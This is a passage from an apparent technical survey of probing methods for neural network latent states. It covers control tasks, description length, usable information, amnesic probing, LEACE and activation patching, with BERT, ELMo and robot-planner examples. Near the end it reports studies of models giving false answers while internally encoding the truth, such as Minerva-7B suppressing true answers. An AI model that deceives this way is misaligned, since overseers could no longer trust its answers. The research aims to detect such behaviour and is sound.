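Hewitt and Liang's numbers are from 2019 and concern ELMo, which few researchers still study. Their method is still used, and Barez and colleagues describe it as the way to check whether accuracy merely reflects a probe's capacity. However, what receives the random label has changed. Words recur, so memorizing a word's label helps a probe at test time, but a news article or a robot's plan may occur only once, in which case memorizing its label doesn't help.

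In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six African languages and found positive selectivity in every layer for all of them except Igbo. Their other tasks were sorting news articles by topic, where the label belongs to a whole text, and finding names, which can span several words. Assigning a random label to each word suits neither task, so they compared those probes with probes on untrained networks.

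*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D, and reports that probes on the real answers beat this control by more than 25 percentage points. But if the test questions don't also appear in training, memorizing answers doesn't help, and no probe can be expected to score above 25% on the random ones. Subtracting the control accuracy is then the same as subtracting chance, and doesn't show whether the probe learned to work out the real answers itself.

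A better adaptation builds the control around a shortcut that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching (copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another) will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can do well on it only by learning each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An engineer could likewise shuffle damage labels among plans at the same time step.

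*Excess Separability* (2026) uses a second control besides random labels, the strongest classifier found using only surface differences between the two groups of texts. This guards against a probe that relies on something that accompanies the property of interest, a problem that random labels alone can't detect. In the dataset where the vase nearly always stood on the right, for example, a probe that used only the arm's position would do far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

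Selectivity can also take odd values. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures it throughout the training of two language models. On some tasks it exceeds the real probe's score, because the control probe can't predict words it has never seen. On two others it is negative at every stage. The control score hardly changes during training, so subtracting it mostly shifts the real probe's curve up or down and makes little difference for tracking progress within one model.

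### Networks with random weights

The other common baseline leaves the labels alone and randomizes the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. To rule out the equivalent for probes, a researcher trains one probe on the real network and one on each of B copies with random weights, and calculates

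p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies the lowest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

The test was first tried on BERT with film reviews. Probes for whether a review was positive did far better than guessing on every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random copies on any layer. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers passed. In a third trial, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from a small model, Pythia-160m, and the random copies kept its trained word vectors but had random layers above them. The word vectors alone gave a score of about 0.45 out of 1. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the random copies was statistically clear.

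Randomizing the whole network tests whether training made a difference at all, while randomizing only the upper layers tests what those layers add to the word vectors. Neither comparison measures how much information the network holds, because a random network usually preserves its input (this follows from the data-processing inequality and the injectivity theorem for language models). A trained network can beat a random one only by making the answer easier to extract, and the next three methods try to define "easier to extract" more exactly.

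### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the length of a message. Alice has the latent states x₁, …, x_n and their labels y₁, …, y_n. Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe p, the cost would be the probe's total cross-entropy:

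L_p = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also pay for it. One way is to send the weights. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It is small when the probe needs only a few weights or when approximate values are enough. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels given those weights.

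The online code never sends any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that portion, use them to compress the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far. With portions ending at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_{θ_i}(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their states), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

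A probe that learns the rule from a few examples compresses nearly everything after them. One that has to memorize compresses badly until late.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe. The lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits. Sending the labels without any learning would take about 5,100.

| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
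|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With word vectors only, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to transmit. The variational code gave the same pattern. It also removed unneeded units during training. For ELMo's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's upper two layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. In another ELMo experiment, transmitting the real tags took 192,000 bits with the trained first layer and 294,000 with a random one, though the accuracies were only about two points apart (97.8% and 95.7%).

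Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. The real tags take fewer bits to send from the first layer, which had the lower selectivity.

The method still depends on the probe's design. For 1,000 arm-and-vase trials, a linear probe on (a, v) can't compress the damage labels at all, so they take 1,000 bits to encode. On (a, a·v), it learns the rule almost at once, and the labels take a small fraction of that. A two-layer probe compresses the labels well on either state, because it can learn the four cases quickly.

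### Usable information

Since the choice of probe can't be avoided, it can become part of the definition. Xu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name V-information, where V is a stated class of probes. Suppose a probe f in V gives outcome t the probability f[r](t) when it reads latent state r. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the cross-entropy of its best member:

H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](t)

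(Strictly it is an infimum, since some classes only approach the minimum.) Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best member of V that ignores the latent state:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller classes it can be much lower, and the arm and the vase are an extreme case. If V contains only linear probes, weights that raise the score of one damaging case lower the score of the other by the same amount, and the drop increases cross-entropy more than the rise reduces it. The same holds for the two harmless cases, so the best linear probe gives every case a damage probability of one half, and its cross-entropy is 1 bit. A probe that ignores the state also has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so linear usable information is 1 − 1 = 0, although mutual information is 1 bit.

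The result is specific to this class and to log-loss. A linear rule can still classify three of the four cases correctly. If the class also included a probe that applies that rule and then outputs the true frequency of damage on each side of the line (1 on one side, 1/3 on the other), that probe could extract 0.311 bits.

If the model multiplies the two sides and its next layer contains (a, a·v), a linear probe can put a weight k on the product and zero on everything else. Its loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows.

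| Latent state | Mutual information | Usable by two-layer probes | Usable by linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, v) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (a, a·v) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The multiplication created a bit of linearly usable information, whereas the data-processing inequality says that processing cannot create mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the same point with encryption. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but anyone without the key would rather have the plain text, because decryption has made that information usable. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, while Pimentel and colleagues saw a reason to doubt probing.

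This gives "the model has worked out the damage" a definite meaning: some class of probes can predict damage better from the latent state than from the model's input. The meaning is weaker than it sounds, because a layer with random weights can also create usable information. If a and v pass through a few dozen ReLU units with random weights, the four points of the square will almost certainly no longer lie in one plane, and a linear probe can then separate the damaging cases from the harmless ones, even though the layer was never trained to predict damage. A rise in usable information is therefore better evidence of learned computation when random weights don't also produce it.

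### Credit for what the latent state adds

Suppose a latent state records only the tags that a word's identity doesn't reveal, such as whether "love" is a verb in this sentence. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this state would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, and subtracting one score from the other would suggest that the state contributes nothing. Hewitt and colleagues fix this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B together with the latent state R, and the other reads B together with a row of zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates conditional usable information:

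I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

In the lopsided data, for example, the vase is on the right in 95% of trials. Suppose the baseline is the arm's side and the latent state contains only the vase's side. The arm's side alone gives 0.714 bits about damage and the vase's side alone gives none, so simple subtraction gives the latent state a score of −0.714 bits. Conditional probing with two-layer probes gives it 0.286 bits, which is all the information the arm's side leaves unexplained. With linear probes the score is zero, because they can't represent how the two sides interact. If the baseline is instead both sides, (a, v), and the latent state adds their product a·v, linear conditional information is also 0.286 bits. It would be a full bit if the vase stood on each side equally often, because a linear probe on (a, v) would then get no information about damage.

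Hewitt and colleagues used the method to re-examine ELMo's layers, with its basic word vectors as the baseline. On a coarser set of part-of-speech tags, simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, while conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20. As Hewitt and Liang suspected, the second layer had lost more information about word identity than about grammar, but the first layer still scored slightly higher. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, the part-of-speech information that context adds also lasted into much deeper layers than it had appeared to from the ordinary scores.

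Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling matters when the data change. In one of Garg's experiments, the probe score for a hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data. The new data revealed less about the quantity, so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Without the ceiling, the drop in score would look like a representation breaking down.

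Garg then rechecked several well-known probes for language models. Classifiers that only counted short sequences in the text of a conversation identified a user's age, gender, education and economic status with 92% to 98% accuracy, and the published probes on the model's activations scored 94% to 98%. The accuracy of those probes therefore adds almost no evidence that the model represents its users. The gap was much larger for probes of whether a statement is true. When Garg trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier was at chance and the published probes reached 97%.

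For the Othello network, a floor based on who had placed each disc, ignoring flips, scored 80%, higher than the linear probe for black or white. The linear probe for "mine or yours" scored far above its own floor of 81%. A score below the floor does not prove that the activations add nothing, because this formula subtracts separate scores, as the older method does. Garg also gives a conditional version that avoids this problem. Under the simpler formula, the linear probe for "object held" in Guo and colleagues' household tasks recovers about 90% of the gap between their best text baseline and a ceiling of 100%.

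Even a probe that passes all these comparisons may be decoding information that the model does not use. Garg states that the method does not test causal use, and *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026), which uses a random network as its floor, likewise treats its probes as evidence of what a model represents and makes no claim about what the model uses. Usable information is information that the probes in V can use, and the part of the system that chooses actions may work very differently from those probes. If the arm's latent state is (a, a·v) but the planner uses only a, the linear usable information about damage is a full bit, yet the arm still hits the vase whenever the vase stands on the side with the shorter path.

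## The view that only intervention shows what the model uses

Two planners can store the same latent state, (a, a·v), even if one drops every plan for which a·v is +1 and the other ignores a·v. Any probe gets the same score on both, so researchers who hold this view intervene on the latent state instead to see whether a planner uses a·v.

### Properties that a task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode a property only when their training task requires it. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large set of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to choose an answer, since tense never varies. They built similar sets in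 which every subject was singular or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

They then froze the networks and trained probes to predict tense, subject number and object number in sentences where these did vary. The words that carried a property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorizing words could not raise accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

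| Network and training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, property varied | 82.4 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Sum of word vectors, property constant | 82.2 | 75.7 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent network, property varied | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Recurrent network, property constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |

Across twelve comparisons, including those with two further versions of the recurrent network, the probe's accuracy never fell by as much as three points when the property was useless for the task.

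Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's score for tense in the recurrent network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In a separate experiment with artificial data, networks even encoded a property that occurred purely as random noise.

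These results show that the probe would have scored about the same whether or not the networks trained on ordinary data ignored tense, so they don't prove that the networks ignored it. Similarly, a robot's camera encoder may well record where the vase stands simply because the vase is in the picture, whether or not the robot uses that information.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test. If a model uses a property, taking the property out of the latent state should change what the model does. For a property with two values, the procedure has four steps:

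1. Train a linear probe for the property. Call its weights w.
2. Subtract from every latent state h the part that lies along w:

   h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the probe's direction w from the model's state gives a new state h̃ for which w·h̃ is zero in every case, so the probe can no longer tell the cases apart. The new state lies in the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. The property may also lie along another direction, so the researcher trains a new probe on the changed states, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The researcher then passes the resulting state to the rest of the model and compares the output with the original output.

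Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative null-space projection, or INLP. INLP turns (a, a·v) into (a, 0) in both planners. The first planner can then no longer avoid the vase, while the second chooses as before.

Almost any change to a latent state can worsen the output, so a worse output does not by itself show that the model used the property. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second restores the property by attaching 32 numbers that identify its correct value and retraining the layer that reads the state. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

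They changed BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After targeted removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
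| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt the model's word prediction. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Some scores were higher after the information was restored than they were originally, because the retraining adds three or four points on its own.

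The large effect of removing dependency labels is little evidence that BERT uses them. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions leaves little of the vectors. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage, and restoring the labels reversed only part of the original damage.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (0.085), but with only six points that could easily be chance. The phrase results are better evidence, though they depend on the task. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The researchers also suggest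 that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

### When the probe picks up something else

INLP removes whatever the probe relies on, which may not be the property the probe is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under very favourable conditions.

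Let a latent state be (d, s), where d is +1 if a plan causes damage and −1 if it doesn't, and s is +1 for a short route and −1 for a long one. The planner uses only s and picks the plan with the higher value. Suppose every short route in the probe's training data caused damage and no long route did, so the only states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe that leaves the widest gap between these two groups gives equal weight to d and s, although d alone would separate them. Removing the direction (1, 1) replaces s with (s − d)/2.

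| Plan | d | s before | s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and harmless | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and harmless | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long and harmful | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The planner rated both short routes equally before the intervention, and now it rates the harmless one higher. The attempt to delete damage information has made the ratings depend on damage, which they didn't before. A researcher who saw the planner's choices change might well report, wrongly, that it had been using damage all along.

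Neither control would catch the mistake. In a latent state with hundreds of numbers, removing a random direction would barely change s. Giving back the correct value of d would let the retrained layer recover the route length exactly, because the original s equals twice its new value plus d. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the property again may make up for the loss of unrelated properties.

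The theorem doesn't require training data as extreme as in this example. Even if a linear probe can be perfect using the damage numbers alone, the widest-gap probe will also use the route numbers if they separate just the cases closest to the first probe's boundary. The proof assumes that the two kinds of information sit in separate numbers, centred on zero. Kumar and colleagues also show that further rounds of projection can't undo the harm done by the first and may eventually shrink the whole state to zero. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

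When possible, a good remedy is to train the probe on balanced data. If all four plans in the table are equally common, the best probe ignores s and the removal doesn't affect route length. Balancing the data is easy in a simulator, but recorded robot trials already contain their own correlations, and an engineer can balance only the features that someone has thought of.

### Removing less

Using fewer projections should also do less damage to other information in the model's states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with two methods meant to limit this damage. Mean projection trains no probe. For each class, it removes the one direction given by the difference between the average state of that class and the average of all the others. For dependency labels this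 means 41 directions, whereas the paper's rerun of INLP needed 779 projections. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property while changing the states as little as possible.

Each cell gives word prediction after targeted removal and then after random removal, in percent. It was 94.1% before any removal.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
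|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the rerun of INLP, random removal hurt performance more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results can't show that the model uses those two properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always hurt more. Removing dependency labels with these methods had a believable effect of 7 to 15 points, and restoring the labels brought accuracy above 96% in every case.

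The same table also shows a smaller effect for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points in 2020, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. BERT still seems to use the property, but the size of the effect depends on the removal method, so any figure should be quoted with its method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase experiments. A more selective linear method would probably not lower accuracy there either, since even INLP's less selective removal did not.

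### Linear removal and non-linear information

All three methods can remove only linear information. In the original arm and vase example, where the latent state is (a, v), the damaging states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so mean projection finds no direction to remove. LEACE has no linear information to erase and leaves the states as they are. INLP stops at once, because its first probe does no better than guessing.

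A planner that multiplies a by v in its next layer will still avoid the vase after any of these procedures. If a researcher found damage with a two-layer probe and then tried to remove it with a linear method, the method would remove nothing, but the unchanged behaviour would look like proof that the planner ignores damage.

Elazar and colleagues reason that a model can't be using information that a probe fails to find. The planner is a counterexample whenever the probe is linear. Some evidence from real models also counts against this reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that added vectors to the activations of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to make them carry out tasks. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods all failed to find the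 answer.

A more powerful eraser would have a different problem. Because a and v together determine whether the vase breaks, erasing all information about damage means erasing at least one of them, and the planner presumably needs both to steer the arm. Most consequences are likewise determined by the situation and the action, so the better a latent state describes those two, the harder it is to delete only the consequence.

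Researchers can remove one particular encoding of the damage. If the state is (a, v, a·v), they can set the third number to zero and keep a and v. Those two numbers still contain all the information about damage, so if the planner starts hitting vases, it must have been relying on the precomputed product.

### Complete and selective interventions

How would anyone know whether an intervention had done what it was supposed to do? Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure this with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This selectivity has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.)

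Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention and P* the probabilities it should give. The distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. P* puts all its probability on the new value if the aim is to swap one value for another, and is uniform over the k possible values if the aim is to remove the property.

completeness of a swap = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*)

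selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m, for a property that should not change

Here m is the largest possible shift. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that changes nothing gets no credit for being perfectly selective.

Their test was on verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the missing verb should be "locks", because "boy" is singular. The researchers changed the number of the subject and checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", stayed the same. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent. These are the results for the last layer, each at its most reliable setting:

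| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP the validation probe still assigned, on average, about 83% probability to one of the two options, singular or plural. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but pushes each state across the boundary. At most settings, this removed nearly all of BERT's 98.6% accuracy on the verbs, which is strong evidence that BERT relies on the subject's number there.

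Canby and colleagues think the difference comes from removal itself. A singular subject can be replaced with a plural one, but no English sentence has a subject without number. An emptied state therefore corresponds to no possible input, and a validation probe's output on it may be meaningless. INLP's low completeness may partly be a measurement error, and BERT's behavior may change partly because an emptied state is unlike anything in its training.

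They reply that Kumar's kind of criticism applies mainly to linear removal. They add that the earlier critics tested whether someone could retrain a model to use what was left of a property, when the question is whether the existing model uses it. Swapping has limits too. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in all twelve. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to newer models, including Llama 3 8B.

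Selectivity is harder to establish than these figures suggest, because Canby and colleagues checked only one other property and a large model encodes many. An edit is most likely to also change properties closely related to its target. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that language models encode an argument's validity and the plausibility of its conclusion along similar directions, and that pushing a model's activations along either direction biases its judgements of the other property. A researcher who edits a model's representation of validity will therefore also change its representation of plausibility.

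### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a real run of the model. As Barez and colleagues describe the version that tests probes, researchers run the model on an input with the property and save the latent state h₁. They then run it on an input without the property, and replace only the part of that run's state h₂ that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃₂ = h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·w / ‖w‖²) w

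If the output for the second input shifts towards the property, the patched part contains information that the model uses. Amnesic probing tests whether a model needs the information to behave as it does, while patching tests whether supplying the information is enough to change the behaviour.

Suppose a planner with the state (a, v, a·v) is considering a plan in which the arm and vase are both on side +1, so the state is (1, 1, 1) and the vase would break. A researcher replaces the third number with the one from a harmless run, which gives (1, 1, −1). If the planner now accepts the plan, it relies on that number. But no real situation produces this state, because the vase always breaks when it is on the same side as the arm, so the planner might also be responding to the contradiction. Copying the whole state from the harmless run avoids this problem, but then any difference between the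 two situations could have caused the change. The result may also depend on which layer and text position the researcher patches.

Researchers also use patching to study why a model fails to give an answer that probes can read. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3.5-9B on logic questions, each in an original and an equivalent form. On some short questions the model answered "yes" almost every time, yet linear probes could read the correct answer from its activations with an AUROC of 1.00 for the original form and 0.92 to 1.00 for the equivalent one. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers then patched states from the original form into runs on the equivalent one. They treat the results as supporting evidence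 about why a question's form matters, not as a complete explanation. As the questions grew more complex, the correct answer also became harder to read with a linear probe, whose AUROC for the equivalent form fell from 0.98 to 0.54 at one layer.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Truth probes resemble damage probes in that people want both to reveal what a model believes. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer wrongly, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

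To find out what the probe was detecting, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each latent state as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a varying strength. They ranked its 16,384 features first by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and then by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

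They then removed groups of features and let the model continue from the altered state. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Sixteen features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The model went on giving well-formed answers throughout. A second set of runs compared more groups, all of the same size except for the whole direction:

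| Removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's own output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the most predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
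| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe moved its output three times as far as the shared features did but flipped half as many answers. A feature can align with the probe but rarely be active, and then its large weight means little. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for how strongly the features were active, the probe was a good guide to what affects the answer. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring a mechanism from the probe's weights, but much weaker evidence against the probe itself, whose direction as a whole clearly affects the model's answers.

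The main comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their predicted effect on the answer. Choosing by that prediction alone produced only 5.4%, so it can't fully explain the result. But when they ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy was already low because the model had been told to answer wrongly, and it fell further, from 40.3% to 33.0%, which means about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong. The features had evidently been pushing the model towards "True", mostly on statements that were true. Removing them gave the researchers some control over the model's answers but did not make it more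 honest.

### A verdict that never reaches the answer

Another study from the same month shows why it matters what counts as behaviour. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to check 1,200 logical conclusions. Half were valid, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single change of meaning. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200. Linear probes on its activations scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and also worked on logical structures that were not in their training data. They still scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusion contained the same words as the valid one.

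The model's numerical scores for "YES" and "NO" showed that information about validity reached the output. The margin between the two separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89, but the margins were shifted so far towards "YES", by about 4.6 standard deviations, that even a lower margin led to the same answer. Someone who looked only at the answers would therefore conclude that the model encodes validity and doesn't use it. Across 90 set-ups with five models, accuracy was consistently lower where the shift was larger (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the cases changed far less.

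If someone removed the verdict from this model's latent state, the model would probably still answer "YES" every time. Researchers who only counted changed answers would therefore miss the model's use of the verdict, which they could detect by comparing the margins. The same could happen with a planner that rates a route slightly lower for being harmful but still chooses it because it is much shorter. Researchers who test a damage probe should record how the planner rates all the routes as well as which one it takes.

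### Positive and null results

Suppose that removing the direction of a damage probe changes a planner's choices, that removing random directions does not, and that a check on balanced data shows that information about route length and the arm's position survived. This is good evidence that the planner's choices depended on something along that direction, at that layer and in the situations tested. It doesn't show that the planner was trying to avoid damage, because a planner that sought out damage would be affected too. How the choices change can settle this, because a planner that had been avoiding damage should choose damaging routes more often once it loses the information. Even then, the planner may not have a belief about damage, since using the information is only one of the conditions philosophers place on belief.

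A null result has more possible explanations. The model may ignore the information, but it may also have a second copy in another layer or at another position in the text, which is why Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from unchanged performance that the model doesn't use the information. The model may also have used the information before the point of intervention. The intervention may have removed only part of the information, or the measure of behaviour may be too coarse to detect a change. Poor behaviour can't replace the experiment either, because a model that acts badly even though a probe decodes consequences from it accurately may be using that information badly rather than ignoring it.

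The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to change. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe could detect when the language model Minerva-7B was suppressing a true answer and giving a false one. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 cases, while removing the direction associated with the false answer's word restored it in 11. If the researchers had tried only the probe's direction, they might have concluded that nothing at that stage of the model controlled the false answer.

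Null results are common, at least when the intervention adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters during training. At the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, linear probes could already read the target properties almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.990). Yet the intervention had practically no effect on the output in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. A second family of models showed the same pattern more weakly. Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it becomes causally effective. That fits the data, but the probe may instead have found a direction that never becomes the effective one, as in Minerva.

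A null result is more convincing if the same intervention changes the behavior of a model known to use the information. For a damage probe, engineers could train a second planner with an explicit penalty on predicted damage, confirm that it avoids vases, and remove the probe's direction from its latent state. If the second planner starts breaking vases while the original behaves as before, the original probably wasn't using the information. If neither planner's behavior changes, the experiment has failed to detect a use that the engineers know exists.

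## The view that a belief must guide the model and can be wrong

On the fourth view, even a successful intervention is not enough to show that a model has a belief. BERT relies on the number of a subject when it predicts a verb, and a thermostat relies on the temperature when it switches on the heating, but few people would call either of these a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which the model marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses that mark to determine its output. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work for language models. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money.

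### Four standards

They propose four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like.

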